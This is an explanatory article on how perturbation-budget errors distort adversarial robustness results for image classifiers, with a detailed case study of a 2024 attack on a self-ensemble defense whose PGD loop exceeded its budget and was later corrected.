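# Perturbation budget errors in adversarial robustness evaluation and how to audit the code

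## What a perturbation budget is and how an error in it changes the result

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker alters a photograph's pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice, and an image classifier mislabels an object it had labeled correctly. Researchers measure how well a model resists this by limiting how far an attack may change each input, running the attack, and counting how often the model is still right. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The count depends heavily on the budget, so if a paper reports one budget but its code enforces another, the published result is wrong. The model looks less robust than it is if the code allows too much change, and more robust if it allows too little.

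The budget is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defenses, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. Evaluations usually assume "white-box" access, meaning that the attacker knows the model and the defense completely. The budget is the main part of the capabilities. For an input x and a distance D, a changed input x′ counts as an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′.

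Without such a limit, robustness claims would be either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and count the model's answer of "dog" as a successful attack. The limit is a proxy for the requirement that the correct answer has not changed.

### Three measures of a change

A program treats an image as a list of numbers. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Attack code usually divides these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and papers usually quote budgets on that scale. A budget of 8/255, about 0.0314, therefore means eight of the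 255 steps between black and full brightness. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) states its own limit on both scales, as 16/255 for scaled images and 16 for 8-bit ones.

Write δ = x′ − x for the change. Three norms are in common use for its size:

- ℓ∞: the largest |δᵢ|, that is, the largest change to any one value.
- ℓ2: √(Σ δᵢ²), the Euclidean length of the change.
- ℓ1: Σ |δᵢ|, the sum of the absolute changes.

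An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so an attack can change every value by up to ε at once. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others.

Standard benchmarks have conventional budgets. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, fix ℓ∞ at 8/255 and ℓ2 at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ at 4/255 for ImageNet, a large set of full-size photographs. The usual ℓ∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3, and the usual ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12. RobustBench takes its thresholds from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. That is a judgement about what people can see, and it varies with the data. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10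 images unrecognizable. Outside these benchmarks, researchers choose their own budgets. For example, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for medical images and treats 8/255 as the common choice for natural ones.

Budgets in different norms can't be compared by their numerical values alone. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 length of about 96, both far above the usual budgets in those norms. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attack change twelve values from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 values by about one grey level each. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a change of about 2.3 grey levels per value. A budget of 0.5 is therefore routine in ℓ2 but far too large in ℓ∞, for reasons given at the end of this section.

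### Robust accuracy and the PGD attack

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack that tries to find one harmful change per image, and report the share of images on which the attack fails.

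Papers that propose attacks more often report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack makes the model err. If the attack starts only from images that the model classifies correctly, measured robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. For example, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy and a 40% attack success rate has a measured robust accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. Some papers count attack success differently, and this formula doesn't apply to their results.

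The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of both attack and defense by writing robustness as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, L for the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), and S for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximization is the attack. The outer minimization is adversarial training, which fits the model to the attacked images in place of the clean ones. PGD tackles the inner problem by small steps. Under an ℓ∞ budget, with x₀ the original image, xₜ the image after t steps and α the step size, one round looks like this:

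```
u      = xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))       signed gradient step
v      = min(max(u, x₀ − ε), x₀ + ε)         clamp to within ε of the ORIGINAL image
xₜ₊₁   = min(max(v, 0), 1)                   clamp to the valid pixel range
```

For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction that increases the loss. The attack keeps only the sign, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α. The two clamps together form the projection, which returns any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it.

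If a value starts at 100/255, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, and the gradient always points up, four steps bring it to 108/255. The fifth would make it 110/255, but the first clamp returns it to 108/255, where it stays. If a dark value starts at 3/255 and the gradient points down, two steps bring it to −1/255. That is still within ε of the original, so the first clamp does nothing and the second raises it to 0, which means the value can fall by at most 3/255. Each value has its own interval, which *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) writes as [max(x − ε, 0), min(x + ε, 1)]. The order of the two clamps makes no difference, because the limits act on each value separately and the original lies inside both.

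The size of the perturbation depends heavily on which image the first clamp uses as its reference. If the code clamps to within ε of xₜ, the image from the previous step, a step of 2/255 never reaches the limit of 8/255, so the changes accumulate. Attacks have exceeded the budget many times over, though not necessarily because of this bug. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) corrected a bug in their own earlier attack that had made perturbations ten times larger than the defense's bound. Fort's *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives the largest perturbation as 160/255, twenty times the budget.

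Projection needs more care for the other norms. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ℓ2 recipe as projecting first onto the pixel range and then onto the ball of radius ε. This yields an allowed image, but not necessarily the nearest one. An exact ℓ1 projection has to handle the sum limit and the pixel range together, and attacks that did not do so missed part of the allowed set.

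### Why an attack gives only a bound

Let R(ε) be the true robust accuracy and A the accuracy measured under attack. Suppose that the attack keeps every changed image within ε. An image counts towards R(ε) only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change, including the one the attack found. Every such image therefore also counts towards A, so R(ε) ≤ A. This upper bound holds however weak the attack is. If the attack does nothing, A is just the ordinary accuracy. Lower bounds have to come from certified methods, which prove that no harmful change exists for a given image. Croce and colleagues leave these methods out of the leaderboard because they often underestimate robustness significantly.

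Now suppose the attack used a larger budget ε′. The same argument shows only that R(ε′) ≤ A. The larger allowed set contains the smaller one, so R(ε′) ≤ R(ε), and A may be above or below R(ε). For example, suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 50% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255. If an attack meant for 8/255 goes up to 16/255 and leaves 25% accuracy, that is a valid result for 16/255, but reporting it for 8/255 understates the model's robust accuracy by half. A weaker attack at 16/255 might leave 50%, which is correct for 8/255 only by luck, or 60%, which is too high.

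This is also why Carlini and colleagues insist that attack papers keep to the defense's own threat model. If a defense is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger change does not refute that claim, though it may still be useful research.

If an attack uses too small a budget, or searches badly within the right one, the inequality R(ε) ≤ A still holds, but the bound is looser. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested one CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 with two attacks. The model's accuracy was 53.58% under ten-step PGD with five restarts and 48.51% under AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of four attacks with fixed settings. Both figures are valid upper bounds, and the lower one is closer to R(ε). The gap can be much larger. In the results table that Croce and Hein (2020) published with *AutoAttack*, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry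 and colleagues falls from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while a 2020 defense by Jin and Rinard falls from 71.22% to 1.35%. Some of the reported figures in that table come from subsets of the test set or from other models with the same defense, but these differences don't explain a fall of 70 points. AutoAttack's own bounds can also be loose. Liang and colleagues ran two of its four attacks for longer on samples of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and found that the default number of iterations mostly stops the search too early.

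An attack can also leave part of its budget unused when the code enforces the limit correctly. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) runs two single-step attacks with the same nominal ℓ∞ size, ε. The first adds ε times the sign of the gradient, which moves practically every value by the full ε. The second divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies by ε, which moves one value by the full ε and most of the others by much less. The first attack therefore changes the image far more. The paper also reports the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 sizes measured after clamping, so readers can see how much of the budget each attack used.

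Whether clamping wastes budget depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞ it wastes none, because each pixel has its own limit and an unused allowance can't be moved to another pixel. The pixel range does shrink the allowed set, but only slightly on CIFAR-10. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* puts the average loss of volume at a factor of 2⁸⁴, which over 3,072 values makes each interval about 2% narrower. On MNIST, most background pixels are exactly 0 and lose half their interval. Under ℓ2 or ℓ1, clamping does waste budget, because the attack could have used the clipped amount on other pixels. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) describes this for random noise: code scales the noise to the full budget, clipping to the valid range then shrinks it, and the model faces a weaker test than the stated budget implies. The paper's remedy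 is to compute the scale that gives the desired size after clipping.

Some evaluations apply ε only after the attack has run. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, looks for the smallest change that makes the model err, and the evaluator then counts a success only if that change is no larger than ε. A budget error in such an evaluation is an error in this comparison. If the code skips it, every image on which the search succeeds counts as broken, however large the change. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each on the images that have survived so far, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The resulting accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy as long as all four attacks keep to ε. If one exceeds ε, it can push the reported accuracy below the true value, and it will tend to look like the most successful of the four.

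| What the code does | What the measured accuracy bounds | Error in the reported figure for ε |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to ε and searches well | R(ε), closely, from above | None, or slightly too high |
| Keeps to ε but searches badly | R(ε), loosely, from above | Too high: the defense looks stronger |
| Enforces less than ε, or leaves part unused | R(ε), usually loosely, from above | Too high: the defense looks stronger |
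| Exceeds ε | R only at the larger budget | Can be too low: the defense looks weaker |

### Pixel units

The simplest way to enforce the wrong budget is to give the number on a different scale from the model's inputs. Some models take values from 0 to 1, but others use different ranges. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) lists several conventions for ImageNet alone, including ranges of −0.5 to 0.5 and −1 to 1, and 0-to-255 values from which the code subtracts an average. Many models take standardized inputs, which the code produces by subtracting the training set's mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation.

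These input scalings all have the form s = a·x + b, where x is the value on the 0-to-1 scale and s is what the model receives. The shift b cancels when two values are subtracted, so a change of ε in s corresponds to a change of ε/a in x. The factor a is 255 for images scaled from 0 to 255 and 2 for images scaled from −1 to 1. For standardized images, a is one over the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for natural photographs, so a is about 4.

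| Values that the attack works on | Budget in the code | The same budget on 0-to-1 images | Compared with 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8/255 | about 0.00012 | 255 times too small |
| −1 to 1 | 8/255 | 4/255 | Half |
| Standardized, deviation 0.25 | 8/255 | 2/255 | A quarter |
| 0 to 1 | 8 | 8 | No limit at all |

These rows are calculated examples, not a list of known mistakes in published papers. In the first row, the attack can change each pixel value by at most about 0.03 grey levels. If the code then saves the image as whole numbers, rounding removes the change, and the reported robust accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy. In the last row, ε is 8 but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the clamp to within ε has no effect and only the clamp to the pixel range limits the attack.

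Errors at these two extremes should be easy to notice. Errors of a factor of two or four are more dangerous because the result looks plausible. In the AutoAttack table, a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, has 84.92% ordinary accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy at a budget of almost exactly 8/255. If accuracy fell linearly with the budget, half the budget would give about 69% and a quarter about 77%. These are rough estimates, since real curves are not straight. Still, the best model in the table has 65.88% robust accuracy, so mistakenly halving the budget would probably have put the TRADES model above it.

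A budget error can change an attack paper's results just as much. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacks three commercial models that take images and text (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) with a default ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. On a pilot set of 100 image pairs, the average success rate was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. Halving the default budget therefore lowered the success rate by about 32 points, and doubling it raised the rate by 20 points.

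The step size α needs the same conversion as ε, but it is easy to convert only one. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the code correctly sets ε = 8 but leaves α at 2/255. Ten steps can then move a pixel by less than a tenth of one grey level, far short of the limit of 8.

The clamp to the valid range is also written for a particular pixel scale. If the images run from −1 to 1 and the attack clamps to the range 0 to 1, every value below 0 is raised to 0. This can change a pixel by as much as half the full range regardless of ε, so even an attack with a budget of zero would alter the image. Ecosyste.ms' list of issues and pull requests for Torchattacks, a widely used library of attacks, has one entry about the single-step attack changing an image at eps=0 and another about PGD at zero epsilon not matching clean accuracy. A clamp to the wrong range would produce both symptoms, although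 other bugs could too.

Standardization usually divides each colour channel by its own standard deviation, so no single budget is exactly right for all three channels of a standardized input. With the usual ImageNet values of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, a true budget of 8/255 becomes 0.137, 0.140 and 0.139. Under ℓ2, the ball of allowed changes becomes slightly flattened.

Attack libraries mostly handle this by keeping the attack away from the standardized values. AutoAttack takes a model that accepts values from 0 to 1, so the user has to put any standardization inside the model as its first layer. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet*, a tutorial for another attack library, wraps the normalizer together with the classifier and explains that the boundary should hold in the input space, not the transformed one. In Foolbox's example script *single attack pytorch resnet18*, the user declares `bounds=(0,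 1)` and passes the means and deviations separately as `preprocessing`. The attack then works in pixel units, and the library standardizes the values before they enter the network. Foolbox's `transform_bounds` function changes the declared range and updates the preprocessing to match.

Torchattacks, by contrast, treats its input as ordinary pixels by default. The project's page, *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*, tells users with normalized images to call `set_normalization_used` with the mean and standard deviation. This is convenient when the data loader already standardizes images, but a user who leaves out the call gets at most the quarter budget in the table above, and the clamp to the range 0 to 1 also distorts the image.

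Readers may be unable to tell from a paper which budget applied. *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model* (2022) trains a lane-detection model on inputs from −1 to 1 with ε = 8/255. On the 0-to-1 scale, the budget is the usual 8/255 if the code doubles ε to suit the wider range, and 4/255 if it does not. The reported range and ε fit both readings, so they are ambiguous but not evidence of an error. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of image classifiers for financial data, avoids this ambiguity by stating in one sentence that it defines budgets in raw 0-to-1 pixel space and converts them whenever the model takes standardized inputs.

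Croce and Hein disclosed a much smaller discrepancy years ago in a note beside their main CIFAR-10 table. They tested most models at 8/255, but they tested 6 of the 44 entries, including TRADES, at 0.031 because the original papers had used that figure. The table marks these entries with a star. Since 8/255 is about 0.03137, the rounded budget is about 1.2% smaller, or 7.9 grey levels instead of 8.

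On the straight line for TRADES above, accuracy falls by about four points per grey level, so the missing tenth of a level should raise measured accuracy by roughly 0.4 points. Pang and colleagues offer a partial check on this estimate. They trained TRADES models at both budgets in seven matching configurations and ran AutoAttack on each model at its own budget. The 0.031 model scored higher in six of the seven pairs, and its average advantage across all seven was 0.27 points. But the two models in each pair were trained separately, and the differences range from −0.32 to +0.84, so much of this may be noise. A few tenths of a point don't matter for judging whether a defense works, but they can change its rank. In the table, one starred entry at 53.57% is directly above an unstarred one at 53.51%.

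### Budgets at which no model can succeed

Accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. At large ℓ∞ budgets, the pixel range alone sets upper limits on accuracy that hold for any model.

On a 0-to-1 scale, no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every test image into the same solid grey square. A deterministic model gives that square one label, which is correct only for images of that class. The CIFAR-10 test set has equal numbers of ten classes, so robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is at most 10%. Carlini and colleagues state the general rule that no defense can do better than random guessing at this distortion.

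At ε = 1.0, the attacker can replace any image with any other. To defeat the model on a test image, the attacker only needs a picture that the model labels differently. Such a picture always exists unless the model gives every image the same label, so robust accuracy is 0% for all other models. A model that labels every image "cat" keeps its 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every budget.

The same argument applies to points other than grey. Two images of different classes at distance d from each other can both reach the point halfway between them with a budget of d/2. The model gives that point a single label, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two images. This limits robustness in other norms as well. For MNIST, Carlini and colleagues put the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label at less than 9, and rule out any claim of robustness beyond that. The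 halfway argument already limits robustness from a budget of 4.5, because at least half of the digits can then reach a midpoint that an image of another class can also reach.

The ceilings depend on the units. They are 1.0 and 2.0 for images from −1 to 1, and 127.5 and 255 for images from 0 to 255. The last row of the unit table, ε = 8 on images from 0 to 1, is far above both ceilings for that scale. A working attack with that setting should reduce accuracy to zero, so if the measured accuracy is 40%, the attack has failed to find changes that exist.

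## The attack on the self-ensemble defense that exceeded its budget up to twentyfold

In November 2024, four researchers at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind reported that they had broken a new defense for image classifiers. Their attack left the model with only 3.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. But a loop in their code had let the changes to the images grow far beyond that budget. After they fixed the bug and a second team joined them, the best attack left 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The bug had made the defense look weaker than it is, although the corrected figures are still far below those the defense's inventors published.

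### How the defense works

Most earlier gains in robustness came from adversarial training. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make a classifier robust without it. They also presented the defense at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop.

The model receives each image at four resolutions, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels to a side. The code enlarges the small versions to full size and stacks all four, so the network gets twelve colour channels instead of three. It also adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The paper gives the strength of the noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on the 0-to-1 scale. Both are more than three times the attacker's budget of 0.031. The idea comes from the human eye, which constantly makes tiny involuntary movements and so never receives quite the same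 picture twice.

The defense also uses the network's intermediate layers. A deep network computes its answer in many layers, and normally only the last one determines the label. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer, so that every layer gave its own prediction. When they attacked the final prediction, most earlier layers still classified the attacked images correctly. When they attacked an early or middle layer, mainly the layers near it failed. One network can therefore supply dozens of predictions that don't all fail together, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan call the combination a self-ensemble. But these experiments attacked one layer at a time, so they don't show whether a single small change could fool most of the layers at once, which an attack on the whole ensemble has to do.

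The remaining question is how to combine the predictions. An ordinary ensemble averages its members' logits, the raw scores that each member gives to the classes. A single member with an extreme score can then decide the outcome, so an attacker may need to fool only that one. The authors' alternative, CrossMax, takes its inspiration from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. It has three steps:

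1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's highest logit. Its preferred class now has a score of 0 and the others have negative scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor gives it.
3. For each class, take the median of the resulting scores or, in a self-ensemble, the third highest. The class with the largest value wins.

Suppose an attacker has fooled the third of three predictors, and their logits for the classes "cat" and "dog" are (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 10). The averages are 3 for cat and 5.3 for dog, so an ordinary ensemble predicts "dog". The first step of CrossMax turns the logits into (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−10, 0). The highest score for each class is already 0, so the second step changes nothing. The medians are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so CrossMax predicts "cat".

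Together, the second and third steps set a class's final value in a self-ensemble to its third-highest score minus its highest score. This value depends on only two of the predictors, so the rest contribute nothing to the gradient for that class. A small change to the image, or a new draw of the random noise, can change which two predictors count. An attacker who follows the gradient is therefore working against a few layers at a time, and once the attack succeeds against those, others may take their place. The defense's designers intended this and describe it as a game of cat and mouse. But it also makes real robustness hard to distinguish from gradient masking, in which a defense makes its gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

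### The published robustness figures

For CIFAR-10, Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet. With the multi-resolution input alone, it reached 41% robust accuracy at 8/255. The self-ensemble reached 53%, and a combination of three self-ensembles reached 72%. The same three steps on CIFAR-100 gave 25%, 46% and 48%. The best entries on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time, which both used adversarial training, had 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. Adding a little adversarial training raised Fort and Lakshminarayanan's figures to 78% and 51%.

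These results would have been remarkable for a method that needs only a few epochs of ordinary training, but several details weaken them. The CIFAR-10 figures for ResNet152 come from 128 test images, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points at 72% accuracy. The third place that the authors claimed on the leaderboard was therefore uncertain even if the attack was as strong as possible. The CIFAR-100 ensembles were tested on 512 images, which reduces the sampling error.

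The reported accuracy also depended on how successful attacks were counted. Besides the headline accuracy of 48.2% for the best CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training, the authors' table gives 40.6% after the first of two attacks and 37.3% after the second. The defense's randomness probably explains the gap. The lower figures count an image as lost once any attempt has fooled the model, whereas the headline figure comes from feeding the attacked images back into the model, which draws new noise and classifies some of them correctly. For a smaller network that the authors trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures are 64.1% and 44.5%. Either method is defensible for a random model, but the lower figure is closer to what an attacker with several tries would achieve.

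A larger problem was the choice of attack. The authors used the version of AutoAttack for randomized models and took care not to tune the defense against it. Unlike the standard version, this version consists entirely of gradient attacks, which fail against a defense that masks its gradients, whether or not the model is robust.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, had already shown how large the resulting error could be. They put a small denoising network in front of an image classifier, trained only that network for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate, and combined three such models by choosing one at random for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, one such ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack designed for this defense. Square, the one attack in the standard AutoAttack that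 uses no gradients, can partly get around gradient masking in a single model, but it also failed against random ensembles.

That was a different defense, built to expose a weakness in the test, but like the self-ensemble it uses randomness and ensembling. Both also depend on a low learning rate, though this may be a coincidence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that models trained at higher rates kept their ordinary accuracy but lost their robustness. Boytsov and colleagues point out that RobustBench does not accept randomized models, so the self-ensemble's places on the leaderboard came from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own comparison.

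Fort and Lakshminarayanan also had evidence that didn't rely on AutoAttack. An adversarial change looks like noise in most classifiers, but in theirs it often resembled the attack's target class. They proposed that a model whose adversarial changes make sense to people will also be robust. The November attack report described this resemblance as perhaps even more convincing than the benchmark results, but went on to argue that the defense wasn't robust.

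### The attack and the faulty loop

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) argued that the defense appeared robust because its randomness and its method of combining predictions masked its gradients. Before any adaptive attack, the defense's accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The 62% is lower than the headline 72% because they tested a different model. According to Fort, they used a demonstration version from a public notebook, whereas the 72% came from three self-ensembles combined.

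The adaptive attack built on techniques that researchers had used against earlier defenses. An attacker can handle randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise and following the result, a method called expectation over transformation. If a component hides its gradient, the attacker can compute gradients through a smoother approximation and then test the resulting image on the real defense. Boytsov and colleagues used a variant of the second technique on their own masked models and fooled them almost every time.

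Zhang and colleagues added such improvements in stages. The later correction left the results of the first three stages unchanged, confirming that they had stayed within the budget. The last stage, which produced the figures of 3.5% and 0.3%, ran PGD up to twenty times, with each run starting from the image that the previous one had produced.

There is nothing wrong with continuing from an earlier result. In ordinary restarts, PGD begins again near the original image each time and the evaluator keeps the most harmful result. Continuing instead lets the attack refine a promising image over many rounds. But PGD needs two images for this, one to start from and one to measure the budget from, and they must be different after the first round. The code used the previous round's output for both. In simplified form, the faulty loop and the corrected one look like this, with x0 as the original image:

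```
FAULTY                                        CORRECTED

x = x0                                        x = x0
repeat up to 20 times:                        repeat up to 20 times:
    x = PGD(start = x, center = x,                x = PGD(start = x, center = x0,
            eps = 8/255)                                  eps = 8/255)
```

The error was in the call to the PGD function. The function itself correctly clamped its output to within 8/255 of the image it received, so testing it alone would have shown that it enforced the budget. A check at the end of each round would also have passed all twenty times if it compared the output with that round's input.

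If the attack keeps trying to increase a pixel value of 100/255, the first round brings it to 108/255 in both versions. In the corrected loop, it stays there in every later round. In the faulty loop, the second round can raise it to 116/255 and the third to 124/255. After twenty rounds it has reached 255/255, the top of the pixel range, which turns a mid-grey pixel pure white.

After n rounds, the faulty loop can have changed a pixel value by up to 8n/255. When Fort ran the code, the largest changes after each of the first four rounds were 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5, in units of 1/255, against limits of 8, 16, 24 and 32. The slight shortfall is unsurprising, because a value reaches the limit only if every round pushes it as far as possible in the same direction.

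Twenty rounds allow a change of up to 160/255, the maximum in Fort's note and the source of the factor of twenty. This appears to be the limit implied by the loop, not the size of a typical perturbation. The largest change in the note's example image is 83/255, which takes at least eleven rounds to reach and is about ten times the intended budget. The attackers' own correction also gives a factor of about ten.

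From the sixteenth round on, the limit is at least 128/255. This exceeds the grey-square budget of 0.5, so no deterministic classifier could score above 10% on CIFAR-10 or 1% on CIFAR-100. Images that the attack broke in an early round did not need such large changes. But for an image that survived until round sixteen, an adversarial example within the limit had to exist for almost any model.

The accumulated changes also explain why the extra rounds seemed to help so much. In a correct iterative attack, later rounds usually help less and less because the set of allowed images stays the same, but here every round enlarged that set. Some attacks deliberately search at a larger radius and shrink it to ε before they finish, but this loop never brought the image back to within ε of the original.

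The 3.5% and 0.3% figures are valid bounds only for a budget of up to 160/255 and give no information about robustness at 8/255. Until new results were available, the best valid bounds in the paper were from the first three stages.

### How the error came to light

Zhang and colleagues posted their report on 22 November 2024. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked perturbation size, but his results didn't match theirs.

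Fort's failure to reproduce the attack proved little on its own. The defense would show higher accuracy whether the original attack was flawed or his version was weaker, and he had a strong interest in the outcome. He settled the matter by examining the attackers' private code repository, where he found that the perturbations accumulated from round to round.

He informed them shortly before NeurIPS, which began on 10 December. Jie Zhang, the first author, replied by email that same day, saying he had reviewed the code and agreed. On 12 December, less than three weeks after the report appeared, the senior author, Florian Tramèr, publicly acknowledged the error on X and called it "an unfortunate mistake". Neither side seems to have disputed the facts.

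Fort published his note on 22 January 2025, two months after the original report. It includes the four measurements, the PGD function and both acknowledgements, and Fort states in it that the attackers had been unaware of the problem. In February 2025 the attackers replaced *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, whose subtitle stated that the defense "Is Not Robust", with a version under the more neutral title *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. A second team had joined them, and Christian Schlarmann, who did not work on the first version, is now listed as second author. In the corrected report they explain the bug, thank Fort and give a new table of results. They also provide a separate script that checks the perturbations. At least one mirror site still carries the first version under its old title.

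Looking at a few attacked images before publication would probably have been enough to reveal the error, even without the code. A change of 8/255 is hard to notice in most photographs, whereas a change of 83/255 is about a third of the distance from black to white. Fort prints an example of each side by side, and the second is obviously covered in noise.

### The two sets of results

The table below compares the two versions. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals for a sample of 100 test images, the number used to evaluate the attack.

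| Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the adaptive attack | 62% | 48% |
| First three attack stages | same in both versions | same in both versions |
| Best attack, November 2024 (over budget) | 3.5% (1.3–9.2%) | 0.3% (0–4.3%) |
| Best attack, February 2025 | 10.9% (6.2–18.5%) | 13.6% (8.2–21.7%) |

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For n = 100, this is 3.1 percentage points at p = 0.109 and 3.4 at p = 0.136. Subtracting two standard errors from the 0.3% result would give a negative accuracy, so the table uses Wilson intervals, a standard alternative for small proportions.

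One pass over 100 images can yield only whole percentages, so the decimals must come from averaging over repeated passes, which is natural with a random model. Averaging reduces the noise from the model but not the noise from the choice of images. The formula covers both, so the intervals are, if anything, slightly too wide.

The uncertainty is still large enough to rule out some comparisons. The corrected results don't show that the defense works better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, because the gap is 2.7 points with a standard error of about 4.6. They are also too uncertain to rank the defense against another one with, say, 15% robust accuracy.

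The corrected attack lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 51 points from the starting figure, compared with 58.5 points for the faulty attack. On CIFAR-100, the reductions are 34 and 48 points. The corrected attack therefore achieves about 87% of the originally reported drop on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100. Sampling error can't account for reductions of this size, even if the starting figures also come from only 100 images.

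The bug had a greater effect on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the result from 13.6% to 0.3%. The number of classes may contribute to this. When the changes are large enough to destroy an image's content, a classifier gets closer to guessing, and a guess among a hundred classes is right a tenth as often as a guess among ten.

### How robust the defense is

The corrected report still concludes that the published robustness was greatly overstated. Fort maintains that the defense is vulnerable to adaptive attacks but has non-trivial robustness, significantly more than the first report indicated. The numbers are consistent with both positions, which are closer than the exchange might suggest.

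An accuracy of 10.9% or 13.6% is higher than an undefended network's but far lower than adversarial training achieves. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that even ensembles of ten ordinary networks, combined by averaging, fall to about 0% at 8/255. The model that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained in 2017 still has 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, about four times the 10.9% figure.

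Fort objects that the attackers tested a demonstration model. His main counter-evidence is his own correctly bounded adaptive attack on a stronger model, which uses all 54 layers of ResNet152 and kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This does not conflict with the corrected 13.6%, because the models are different. Fort calls his figure preliminary, and his note does not give the number of test images, attack steps or noise draws per gradient. With 100 images, a result of 20% would have a confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29%, which includes the attackers' result.

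Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported 46% on CIFAR-100 for a self-ensemble of the same architecture. If Fort's "more than 20%" means the low twenties, as the wording suggests, then Fort's own adaptive attack removed about half of the published robustness, which supports the attackers' main point.

Both sides' numbers are upper bounds on the defense's robustness that a better attack could still lower, so "non-trivial" currently describes only the robustness that remains under known attacks. The corrected report also doesn't prove that the defense has no robustness, which may be why its title no longer makes that claim.

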